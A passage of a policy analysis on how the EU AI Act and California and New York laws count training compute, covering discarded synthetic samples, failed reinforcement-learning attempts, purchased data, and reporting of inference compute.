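The discarded samples matter this much because the generating model is four times as large as the one in training, and it writes ten tokens for every one the developer keeps. Each kept token takes 8e12 FLOP to obtain and only 6e11 to train on. The total changes quickly with the share of tokens kept:

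| Share kept | Tokens written to keep one trillion | Total counting all samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 trillion | 9.8e24 FLOP |
| 80% | 1.25 trillion | 1.0e25 FLOP |
| 50% | 2 trillion | 1.06e25 FLOP |
| 10% | 10 trillion | 1.7e25 FLOP |
| 1% | 100 trillion | 8.9e25 FLOP |

The developer would cross the threshold if it discarded just over a fifth of the larger model's output. A count of only the kept samples would be 9.8e24 in every row.

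Selecting the samples also takes compute. A reward model with 8 billion parameters that read all ten trillion tokens would add 1.6e23 FLOP, about 1% of the total. Using the 400-billion-parameter model as the judge instead would add 8e24 FLOP and bring the total to 2.5e25.

None of these totals includes the training of the 400-billion-parameter model. If that model had also trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have used 3.6e25 FLOP, more than everything else in the example combined. The exclusion for parent models would leave this compute out of the legal count if training on a larger model's text qualifies as distillation.

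The hardware formula gives the same totals. With 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second, training takes 26 days at 40% utilisation. Generating the synthetic data on the same chips takes 46 days at 20% utilisation. A provider that counted only training would report 9e24 FLOP, and one that counted both would report 1.7e25 FLOP.

The Commission requires an estimate to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9.8e24, the true figure can be as high as 1.27e25, so the example's 1.7e25 is well outside the margin. If the larger model had written 4.6 trillion tokens instead of ten trillion, the true total would be about 1.27e25, which is above the threshold but just within the margin. However, the Commission included the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, and it expects providers to document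 their assumptions. A developer that knew it had left out 3.6 trillion discarded tokens could hardly present the result as its best judgement.

Counting generation can also bring forward the duty to notify the Commission. Once a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, it has at most two weeks to notify. The developer in the example has used 8e24 FLOP by the time its synthetic data is ready. Once it commits to a training run of 9e24 FLOP, it knows that the total will exceed 1e25, even if training has not started.

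### Objections to counting synthetic data

Erben and colleagues recommend leaving most synthetic data out of the count. Their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre gives their own views, not those of the centre or the Commission. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that depend on the state of the model at that point in training. Text that a developer can store and use to train any model meets neither condition. Their count for the example would be 9e24, which excludes even the computation used to generate the kept samples.

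They argue that reusable synthetic text is much like any other dataset, because it keeps its value after the training run and can be used to train different models. An auditor who examined it would struggle to tell which parts a model had written, or which model wrote them. They also want companies that generate their data to be treated the same as companies that acquire it elsewhere, though data bought from another company's model raises separate problems. They acknowledge that recital 111, which names synthetic data generation, weighs against their position.

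The point about reuse is strong. Suppose the developer trains five models on the same trillion kept tokens. The larger model did 8e24 FLOP of work once, but if each of the five counts includes all of it, it adds 4e25 FLOP in total. The annex has no rule for dividing this work among the five models. In defence of the Commission's approach, the threshold is meant as a rough guide to each model's capabilities, and all five benefited from the full selection.

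Erben and colleagues also object that rejection sampling (Best-of-*N* applied to training data) makes the compute per sample inconsistent. One developer might keep the best of 10 responses and another the best of 100, so the same sample could have taken very different amounts of compute.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a standard figure per sample, but the Commission's rule does not need one. A developer only has to know how many tokens the generating model produced in total, or how long the chips ran, and can record either without tracing individual samples. The developer that generated 100 responses used about ten times as much compute, which a count of selected samples would not show.

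A separate proposal by Erben and colleagues would require no detailed tracking of operations that together take less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked for it. They based the 20% figure on how far the two estimation methods disagree. Across 23 estimates, the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the discrepancy to about 18%, which they rounded up.

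If the EU counted synthetic data and also adopted this exemption, a combination that Erben and colleagues do not propose, a developer would have to count its discarded samples before it could know whether the exemption applied. In the example, generating the kept samples takes 8% of a total that leaves out the discarded ones, which would qualify for the exemption, but generating all the samples takes 47% of the full total, which would not.

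Even with a full count, the exemption could hide the fact that training compute had crossed the threshold. The larger model could write 2.8 trillion tokens and stay just under 20%, and the developer would report 9e24 when the true total was 1.12e25. Erben and colleagues argue that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, where an error of this size matters little. That is reasonable for judging what a model can do, but the legal duties start at an exact number.

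The lobbying paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* objected on practical grounds to tracking compute for synthetic data and called for the removal of any requirement to do so. Germany's public register of lobbyists attributes the paper to Microsoft's German subsidiary. The entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that the company sent the paper to the German economics ministry on 23 June 2025, almost four weeks before the Commission published the final guidelines.

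Microsoft argued that a synthetic dataset is unlikely to be used whole in the final training data, and that isolating the compute used to generate the parts that remain is "technically infeasible". The Commission kept the requirement to count compute for synthetic data, but its rule makes much of that isolation unnecessary. A developer that generates a dataset for one model counts all the compute used to generate it, including for data it later discards. In the same paper, Microsoft supported training compute as a practical and "readily trackable" measure, partly because providers already need it to calculate energy consumption.

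The objection is more convincing when a developer draws on a shared store of data. Suppose the developer keeps the trillion synthetic tokens for several projects, and one model trains on 200 billion of them. The other 800 billion are not discarded, because another model may use them later. The annex does not specify whether the first model's count should include the full 8e24 FLOP of generation or only a fifth of it, 1.6e24.

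Microsoft wanted the EU to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 1e26 FLOP, as did Erben and colleagues. The example would then be well below the threshold even with all its discarded samples counted, but a developer using ten times as much compute would face the same question.

### Failed attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own graded attempts at a problem, the developer may delete every attempt afterwards, but that does not mean the low-scoring ones had no effect. One common method weights each attempt by how far its score *r*ᵢ is from the group's average:

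*w*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and four are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. Each attempt is weighted by its score minus the average, which gives 0.75 for correct attempts and −0.25 for wrong ones. The wrong attempts therefore also contribute to updating the parameters, and training makes them less likely. The compute used to train on the wrong attempts counts under both of the Commission's definitions, and the compute used to generate them counts at least under the broad one.

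If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, every score equals the average and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the compute used to write them. The annex to the Commission's guidelines does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but its reasoning about the 100 samples suggests that these attempts still count towards 1e25, because the developer could not know in advance which problems would produce a useful mix of scores.

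Erben and colleagues would count most of this work too, even though they exclude reusable synthetic data. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4e13 FLOP to search possible continuations and only about 1e11 to train on the result. They include the search because its results depended on what the program had learned by then and would have been much less useful for training another model.

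Their guidance is less clear about attempts that have no effect. It excludes computation whose outputs never feed into an update of the final model, and a group of 16 wrong answers seems to fit that description. Erben and colleagues agree with the Commission that reinforcement learning counts in general, but they may disagree about these attempts.

The amount of missing compute depends on how the developer uses the attempts. Suppose the model writes *n* attempts of equal length for each one it trains on. For every token it trains on, the compute is:

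*P* · (2*n* + 6)

If the developer trains on every attempt, *n* is 1 and the total is 8 FLOP per parameter. The standard formula gives 6, which leaves out a quarter of the compute. If the developer generates 16 attempts and trains only on the best, the total is 38 FLOP per parameter. Counting only the training and the generation of the best attempt gives 8, about a fifth of the total.

These differences affect the threshold only if reinforcement learning is a substantial part of training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, used about 20% of its compute for post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. They add that a year earlier they would probably not have expected such a large share. They put one stage of preference training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at about 5e20 FLOP, compared with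 4e25 for the original model's training. The 5e20 figure excludes generating the responses, but the stage was so small that even a large number of discarded responses would hardly have changed the total.

### California and New York

The main American state laws set a higher threshold and define training compute in much less detail. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The act does not mention synthetic data or discarded samples.

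New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version combined a threshold of 1e26 operations with a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and it separately covered some cheaper models distilled from frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. The amended act closely follows California's law, including the threshold of 1e26 operations, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

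If every amount of compute in the earlier example were ten times as large, counting only the kept samples would give 9.8e25 operations, and counting all samples would give 1.7e26. Both figures would be far above the EU threshold. In California, the developer's status would depend on whether the compute used to generate the discarded samples counts as computing power used to train the model.

Without guidance such as the Commission's example of 100 samples, the text of the act does not settle whether discarded samples count toward training compute. The case for counting them is that the developer used them to find better training data, and that the act's list of activities the total must include is not exhaustive. But a developer could argue that generating data beforehand is neither part of the original training run nor a later change to the model.

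The case for counting failed attempts in reinforcement learning is stronger, because California's act explicitly mentions reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate attempts. A developer could still dispute counting the attempts that had no effect on the model, but it would have to explain why they were not part of the reinforcement learning that produced them.

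## Training data bought from another company's model

A developer that buys training data usually can't look up how many samples were discarded, as it could if it had generated the data itself. It receives only the text and an invoice. If the supplier generated ten candidates for each one it delivered, the invoice need not list the other nine. The argument that billing hides compute is strongest in this case, because the developer has a legal reason to estimate the compute and little except the bill to base the estimate on.

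### Whether the duty covers bought data

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should count the forward passes behind any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, and the annex does not specify who must have run them. The AI Act Service Desk, where the Commission answers companies' questions, defines synthetic data as training data produced by algorithms, "including other models". Neither text mentions buying data. But the Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to get the kept ones, and that is equally true when a supplier discarded them.

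A buyer could argue the opposite from recital 111 of the Act, which describes cumulative compute as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". A supplier that generated a dataset in advance and sells it to anyone had no particular model in mind. The argument is weaker for data made to order, and the Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, regardless of intent. It is also unclear whether a dataset that anyone can buy is "publicly accessible", because the annex does not define the term.

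The count excludes the compute used to train the supplier's model. The annex refers to distillation when it describes this exclusion, which left unclear whether the exclusion also covers ordinary synthetic text. The European Commission's Service Desk clarifies that it does by describing the parent model as the one that generates the data.

### Two unknown numbers

The compute the buyer does have to count is roughly:

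*C* ≈ 2 · *N* · *T* · *k*

*N* is the number of active parameters in the supplier's model, *T* is the number of tokens purchased, and *k* is the number of candidates the supplier generated per returned output. If the candidates differ in length, *k* is the number of tokens generated per token delivered. *T* includes any text the buyer later deletes. The formula excludes the compute for reading prompts and scoring candidates.

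Suppose a developer buys one trillion tokens from a supplier whose model has 200 billion active parameters. The supplier used 4e23 FLOP if it delivered everything it generated, or 4e24 FLOP if it generated ten candidates for each output it delivered. The text and the invoice could be identical in both cases.

A supplier that sells only checked work can easily reach a *k* of ten. For example, a vendor might charge a fixed price for each correct solution to a mathematics problem and rerun its model until a solution passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the vendor needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which is ten when *p* is 10% and fifty when *p* is 2%. Problems that the model never solves add attempts but no delivered solutions. By contrast, a developer that uses an ordinary per-token service and selects the outputs itself pays for every candidate, so it already has the token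 count.

The buyer may not know *N* either, since companies often keep the size of their closed models secret. If the buyer knows only that the model has between 50 billion and one trillion active parameters, and that *k* is between one and ten, the compute for its trillion tokens could be anywhere from 1e23 to 2e25 FLOP. No single estimate could be within the Commission's 30% margin of every value in that range.

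Suppliers' terms probably make such purchases less common. In 2025 the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, so a developer of a general-purpose model would have needed a separate agreement. Some open-weight models' licences, such as DeepSeek's for R1, allow others to train on the outputs. A vendor can run such a model and sell the text, and a buyer that knows which model it was can look up *N* but still has to find out *k*. A developer that trains on outputs in breach of a supplier's terms is unlikely to ask the supplier for *N* or *k*.

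### The one-third rule

The unknown *k* can matter to a company that modifies someone else's model as well as to one that trains its own. The European Commission treats the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for the compute used in the modification is one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

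If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is one-third of 1e25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 1e23 for any other model. These fixed limits are left over from an earlier plan. The April 2025 draft, as described in Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, set them at one-third of 1e22 and one-third of 1e25, regardless of the original model's compute. The final version made the test relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

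Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on the trillion purchased tokens. The fine-tuning takes 6e23 FLOP. The table shows the results for different original models. It also includes the previous section's new model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, but with its trillion synthetic tokens now bought from this supplier.

| Case | Limit | Total at *k* = 1 | Total at *k* = 10 | *k* needed to cross |
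|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 1e25 | 9.4e24 | 1.3e25 | Above 2.5 |
| Modified systemic-risk model, original compute unknown | 3.3e24 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | Above 6.8 |
| Modified systemic-risk model, original used 3e25 | 1e25 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | Above 23.5 |
| Modified ordinary model, original used 5e24 | 1.7e24 | 6e23 | 6e23 | *k* has no effect |

So a tenfold difference can decide who carries legal duties. In the second row, a modifier whose supplier discarded nothing has no duties as a model provider, but if the supplier generated ten candidates per output, the same modifier becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, with extra duties. The Commission shifts these duties because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. The last row doesn't depend on *k* because the narrow definition of training compute, which excludes data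 generation, applies to ordinary models.

Classification is harder when the original model is just below the systemic-risk threshold, for example at 8e24 FLOP. The fine-tuning used well under a third of that, so the modifier is not a provider on the narrow definition. But cumulative compute includes the compute behind any weights a model starts from, so the modified model's total is 9.0e24 at *k* = 1 and 1.26e25 at *k* = 10. The second total is over 1e25, which suggests using the broad definition, and on that definition the modification took 4.6e24, more than half of the original's compute. The value of *k* would then determine both the total and which definition applies. The guidelines' rules on systemic-risk modifiers don't resolve this, because they cover only originals already classified as having systemic risk.

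The Commission expects few current modifications to reach one-third of the original model's compute, and calls the test forward-looking. The test may also miss changes that matter. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law blog Technology's Legal Edge reported examples of fine-tuning that quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so a modifier that does this can't be sure that a low compute total settles its status, whatever its supplier's *k*.

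### Hardware the buyer can't reach

A developer that generates data on its own chips can count chip time instead of using the formula. Erben and colleagues note that this works only for hardware the developer controls, and they give closed models behind an API as the main problem case. They conclude that what developers can measure limits what lawmakers can sensibly include in a definition of training compute.

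Their example of how bad this can get is UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers used to teach other models which responses people prefer. Its makers drew on 17 different models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute costs. UltraFeedback is public, so a developer that trains on it can leave out the compute used to generate it. A developer that bought a private collection made the same way would need a sum over all the models:

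*C* ≈ 2 · (*N*₁*T*₁*k*₁ + *N*₂*T*₂*k*₂ + … + *N*₁₇*T*₁₇*k*₁₇)

Even if the vendor lists how many tokens came from each model, the buyer is left with 34 unknowns, two for each model, though most of them may hardly matter. If 16 of the models each had 20 billion active parameters, the other had a trillion, and all 17 supplied equal amounts of text with the same *k*, the largest would account for about three-quarters of the compute. A buyer that can get only one pair of numbers should ask for the largest model's, unless the vendor rejected far more of another model's answers.

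Erben and colleagues wanted the rules to treat companies the same whether they generate their data or acquire it. The Commission's rule does so as written, but the two kinds of company would have different records. A developer that generated ten candidates on its own chips for each output it kept would have logs showing 4e24 FLOP. A buyer of the same data, with only an invoice, might report 4e23 in good faith. A developer close to a threshold would therefore have a reason to buy its data and to avoid asking much about how it was generated.

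### A statement from the supplier

The simplest remedy would be for the supplier to state the compute used for each batch as a single FLOP figure, which covers *N* and *k* together. The buyer would have what it needs for its own count, but it could not work out either *N* or *k* unless it knew the other from elsewhere. This would protect the supplier's trade secrets better than disclosing the model's size.

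The guidelines do not require such a statement. The Act requires model providers to share some information with companies that intend to integrate the model into an AI system, including its architecture and parameters, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that only buys text to train on is not obviously one of them. Even if it qualified, it would learn about the model and not about the candidates behind a particular batch. For now, the buyer has to negotiate a statement into its contract, and it cannot independently check the figure.

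### A default multiplier

A regulator could instead tell buyers to assume a fixed value of *k* when they don't know the real one. The Commission's annex contains no such default, but the voluntary code of practice has a partial precedent for energy use. According to the European Commission's Service Desk, a company under the code that lacks the information to estimate the energy used in training must record what is missing, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, then makes its own estimate.

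With a default of one, a buyer would do best not to learn the supplier's actual figure. With a default of ten, a buyer whose supplier delivered everything would have to count 4e24 FLOP instead of the true 4e23, which would give it a strong reason to obtain that figure. A high default is therefore more useful for encouraging disclosure than as an estimate. A default of ten would still be too low for the vendor that needs fifty attempts per solution, and it would not help when *N* is unknown.

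### An upper bound from the price

A buyer can already calculate an upper limit on the compute behind a batch from the price it paid. If the supplier covered its costs, it spent no more than that price on the compute. Unlike a default multiplier, this limits the product of *N* and *k* directly, so the buyer doesn't need to know either number.

Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 1e25 FLOP of training costs roughly $7 million, and say that compute gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 2.6e18 FLOP after two years. A trillion tokens at $1 per million would cost $1 million, which pays for at most 2.6e24 FLOP. For the 200-billion-parameter model, *k* can therefore be at most 6.5.

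At $40 per million tokens, the output rate in the sixteen-candidate example, the same trillion tokens would cost $40 million. The bound would be about 1e26 FLOP, ten times the systemic-risk threshold, and would allow a *k* of 260. The method is of little use for expensive data because most of the price may cover profit, staff or model development.

The bound works best for showing that a buyer stayed under the threshold. The developer of the new model in the table used 9e24 FLOP for its own training, so it has 1e24 left before the threshold. If it paid less than about $385,000 for the data, it could argue that it stayed under. The argument fails if the supplier sold at a loss or had unusually cheap chips. However, chips have lower utilisation when generating text, so the real compute is likely to be well below the bound. The developer would still owe the Commission a best estimate, which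 an upper bound alone doesn't provide.

### A request from the AI Office

The European Commission can demand information from model providers, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes, but it is less clear whether it can ask a supplier about data sold to another company. Article 91 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, lets the Commission question "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" to assess that provider's own compliance, and in an inquiry into the buyer's model, that provider is the buyer.

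Under a broader provision of the same article, the Commission can seek information from "a provider of a general-purpose AI model" if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts makes a substantiated request and needs the information for its work. That could include a supplier such as OpenAI or Google. With records from both the supplier and its customer, the AI Office could compare the tokens sold with the tokens generated for that customer. Erben and colleagues expect this kind of comparison between providers to make figures more reliable, but not to give complete assurance, because the regulator would still rely on what companies chose to hand over.

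The AI Office may begin more informally. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough. A supplier could volunteer its figures during these discussions.

A vendor that only runs someone else's open-weight model and sells the text is not a model provider, so neither route in Article 91 applies to it. The AI Office could ask the buyer for its contract and invoices, but the buyer would not know how many candidates the vendor discarded unless the contract required the vendor to report that number.

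## What must be reported about the compute used to run models

Neither the EU nor the US federal government requires AI companies to publish how much compute they use to run their models. The legal thresholds apply to training, so there is no official inference total that could omit discarded candidates. Companies must document some related figures, mostly about energy, and six large American companies have promised to hire outside auditors. If a government wanted a proper account of inference compute, the unit it chose would largely determine whether the account included the compute spent on discarded candidates.

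### The EU's model documentation form

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts prepared, includes a form for this purpose. One field is for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and another is for a "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference", in FLOP. For the second field, the provider describes a task and the hardware used, such as generating 100,000 tokens on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, and measures or estimates the number of operations the task took.

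For the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, generating 100,000 tokens takes 2e16 FLOP. The provider would report that same number however many requests it served that year.

According to a footnote, the form covers only information that depends on the model alone, because the energy used in inference also depends on other factors. This scope makes sense for an open-weight model that strangers run on their own machines, because its developer cannot know what they do with it. However, it also leaves out choices that a provider makes on its own servers, including how many candidates to generate. If a service generated sixteen candidates for each one it returned, 100,000 returned tokens would take about 3.2e17 FLOP, but the form would still show 2e16.

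The benchmark could still help an auditor. Dividing 2e16 FLOP by 100,000 tokens gives 2e11 FLOP per token, a figure outsiders usually lack when they estimate compute from a bill. With that figure and a complete token log, the AI Office could calculate the 6.6e15 FLOP used for the sixteen-candidate request. The form has no field for the total number of tokens a provider generates, but signatories also agree to supply any other information the AI Office needs for its tasks, which could include such a log.

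None of this is public. The AI Office sees only the items on the form that it requests, and it must give a legal basis for each request and keep the answers confidential. The European Commission's code only encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information.

A provider may enter "N/A" even for training energy if the company that supplied its chips or computing withheld critical information. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to exempt providers, in certain circumstances, from an energy duty under the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

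### Energy estimates and electricity meters

A metered energy figure includes the energy used to generate discarded candidates, but a calculated figure may omit it. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that providers who do not know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources used. If a provider extended this method to inference and took its token counts from invoices, it would underestimate the energy used by the sixteen-candidate request, because it would count 3,000 tokens when its chips had processed 33,000.

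Since 2024, EU rules have required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their annual energy use, along with measures such as water use and waste heat. The energy total includes the electricity for every discarded candidate generated on the site, as well as for training, cooling and any other customers' work. If a data centre used 500,000 megawatt-hours in a year and a tenth of that went on discarded candidates, the report would show 500,000 megawatt-hours, and a reader couldn't tell how much went on the candidates.

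The Commission may eventually ask for figures that cover more than a single benchmark but less than a whole building. It has commissioned a study on measuring the energy use and emissions of AI, which may lead to an energy label for AI. The study covers operational use as well as training, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. In the consultation for the study, which has now closed, the Commission asked companies how easily they can get the data needed to assess inference energy, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*.

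There is no settled answer on what must be reported about the compute used to run models. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), a paper on AI's environmental impact, found several standard approaches to measuring energy, water or emissions, but none that covered all three.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, considers training energy fairly well understood because a training run is a distinct piece of work, though outsiders still have to trust the developer's data. It considers inference much more complex because so many variables affect it. A server may also handle AI and other work at the same time. An overview by the G7 French Presidency (2026) lists a standard, IEEE P7100, with methods for separating the two. Separating the returned candidates from the discarded ones would be a further step, and only the provider's logs contain the information needed to do it.

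### What replaced the American reporting rules

The United States briefly required companies to report large computing clusters under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. According to Erben and colleagues, companies had to disclose the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 1e20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The order also set a reporting threshold of 1e26 operations for training runs.

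The cluster reports would have shown capacity but not use. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold could handle about 6,000 sixteen-candidate requests per second, or it could train a model instead. The government would have known that the chips existed, but not how many answers they generated or how many of those answers reached anyone.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). His administration then concentrated on other matters. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes three orders from July 2025 on ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centres, and AI exports. CGTN was reporting on a newer order, from June 2026, which told agencies to set up a clearinghouse where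 companies can voluntarily help find and fix software vulnerabilities.

The closest thing to a current federal programme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

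The companies have since agreed that each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

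The published commitments do not include compute records. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the White House described the auditor as monitoring "model safety". The internal controls are meant to ensure that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet every deadline without telling its auditor how many candidate outputs it generates.

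An auditor might still need that number. If a company tests a model's capabilities with one attempt per task and then sells a service that makes sixteen, its tests may understate what the service can do. The scope of the contract determines whether an auditor would ask for the number. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined, so a company and its auditor could agree to exclude compute.

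### More capability from the same training

The main safety argument for reporting inference compute is that repeated sampling can make a system more capable without any further training. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a reliable test can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴺ

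With 16 attempts this is 56%, and with 100 it is over 99%. All three systems have the same training compute, so a threshold based on training compute does not distinguish between them.

The calculated benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on the assumption that they are independent. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others would still score 5% after sixteen attempts at each task. Most real cases are somewhere in between, so the benefit has to be measured.

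Two reports from early 2025 indicate how much extra computing at run time can raise scores. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on hard science questions with computing equivalent to 256 samples. Its release announcement gave 78.2% for the same model without parallel sampling. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested a model called R1-Zero on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model solved 71.0% of them in an average single attempt and 86.7% by majority vote over 64 attempts. The vote cut the error rate from 29% to 13% without further training or any information about which answers were right.

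By 2026 the amounts of inference were much larger. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). This is strong evidence of what a company can achieve by running models on a large scale, but weaker evidence about sampling in particular, because a single result doesn't show how far 100 agents would have got or how much the agents relied on one another's work.

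### The case for leaving it out

Erben and colleagues accept that techniques such as Best-of-*N* may let smaller models reach advanced capabilities. They would still exclude deployment-time sampling from compute thresholds for developers, because downstream users adopt these techniques after the developer has finished the model. They add that combining training and inference compute could be useful in some contexts.

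Like the footnote in the EU form, this reason applies well to open-weight models. It applies less well to OpenAI or Anthropic, because they run their own models for customers and choose how much compute to use on an answer. In their case, the developer is often also the downstream user.

A better reason to keep inference out of the threshold is that total inference compute mostly measures popularity. An answer in the running example takes 6e14 FLOP, so about 17 billion answers add up to 1e25 FLOP. A service with a billion requests a day would pass that total in 17 days without becoming any more capable. Someone using the same model to make 10,000 attempts at one dangerous task would use only about 4e18 FLOP, too little to notice in the total.

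The capability argument supports reporting the compute spent on a single task, for instance the most a provider offers customers or uses in its own tests. A regulator could use that figure without changing the threshold. As Erben and colleagues note, the AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold of 1e25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. Evidence that a modest model becomes far more capable when given a hundred attempts at a task would be relevant to that decision.

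The burden of reporting is a weaker objection for large providers than for small ones. A company that bills by the token already counts tokens, so adding up each model's quarterly total takes little extra work if its logs cover every candidate output. A small firm that runs an open model on rented chips may have no system for counting tokens. Measuring each model's energy use would be harder for both, since they would have to divide the power used by shared servers among the models.

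Confidentiality is a more serious concern. A competitor that knew how many tokens a company generated could estimate its sales, and one that also knew the compute per token could estimate the size of its models. The number of candidates per answer may itself be a trade secret, because a competitor could learn from it how the company gets its results.

The European Commission's form suggests a partial solution. For training compute, the AI Office can see two significant figures, while national authorities see only the order of magnitude. Rounding to the order of magnitude would conceal much about a business but still reveal an elevenfold gap like the one in the example. It could easily hide a twofold or threefold gap, so an authority that wanted to detect ordinary amounts of discarded work would need the more precise figure.

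### Five units for the same request

The table measures the sixteen-candidate request in five possible reporting units. It assumes H100 chips that run at 40% of their peak speed and draw 700 watts each. The third column shows what the request would have taken if the model had written only the returned answer.

| Unit | Sixteen candidates | One candidate | Does it include the discarded work? |
|---|---|---|---|
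| Returned tokens | 2,000 | 2,000 | No |
| Generated tokens | 32,000 | 2,000 | Yes, if the log covers every candidate |
| FLOP | 6.6e15 | 6e14 | Only if the provider starts from all tokens or from chip time |
| Chip-hours | 0.0046 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Energy used by the chips | 3.2 watt-hours | 0.3 watt-hours | Yes, if a meter supplies the figure |

Returned tokens are the easiest to check, because customers have copies of them, but they leave out the fifteen discarded answers and so can't be used to measure compute. Generated tokens include those answers but miss some other compute, such as the scoring. The 8-billion-parameter scoring model from the original example would add 7.7e14 FLOP but hardly any generated tokens. Reports also need to list tokens by model, since generating 32,000 tokens with a model the scorer's size would take less than a tenth of the compute that the large model uses.

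Reporting compute in FLOP would put models of different sizes on one scale. But providers rarely measure FLOP directly, so any gap in the data used to calculate the figure would affect the result. A rule that required providers to report "FLOP used for inference" without specifying the method would let one provider report 6e14 and another 6.6e15 for identical work.

Chip-hours include the scorer, the discarded candidates and the rejected drafts of speculative decoding. They also rise when chips are used inefficiently. If the chips ran at 20% of peak instead of 40%, the same request would take twice as many chip-hours, and an auditor could mistake the inefficiency for extra candidates. Energy has the same weakness, and the reading from a shared meter must also be divided among the workloads it covers. Energy is the natural unit for environmental policy, where wasted electricity matters as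 much as useful electricity.

The most practical combination to report is probably the number of generated tokens for each model and the chip-hours for each type of chip. The token count shows how much text the models wrote, and the chip-hours set a limit on how much work a provider could have left out. The EU form already has a field for training time in "hardware days", such as days of A100 or H100 use, so a similar field for inference would not require a new kind of record.

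A provider could also report the ratio of generated to returned tokens without revealing its sales. For the example request, the ratio is 16. An average over a whole service would be much less informative because it could obscure heavy sampling on a few requests. If 1% of requests used sixteen candidates, the rest used one and all answers were equally long, the average would be 1.15. A regulator interested in capability would need the ratio for the most intensive product or task.

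### Work without a customer

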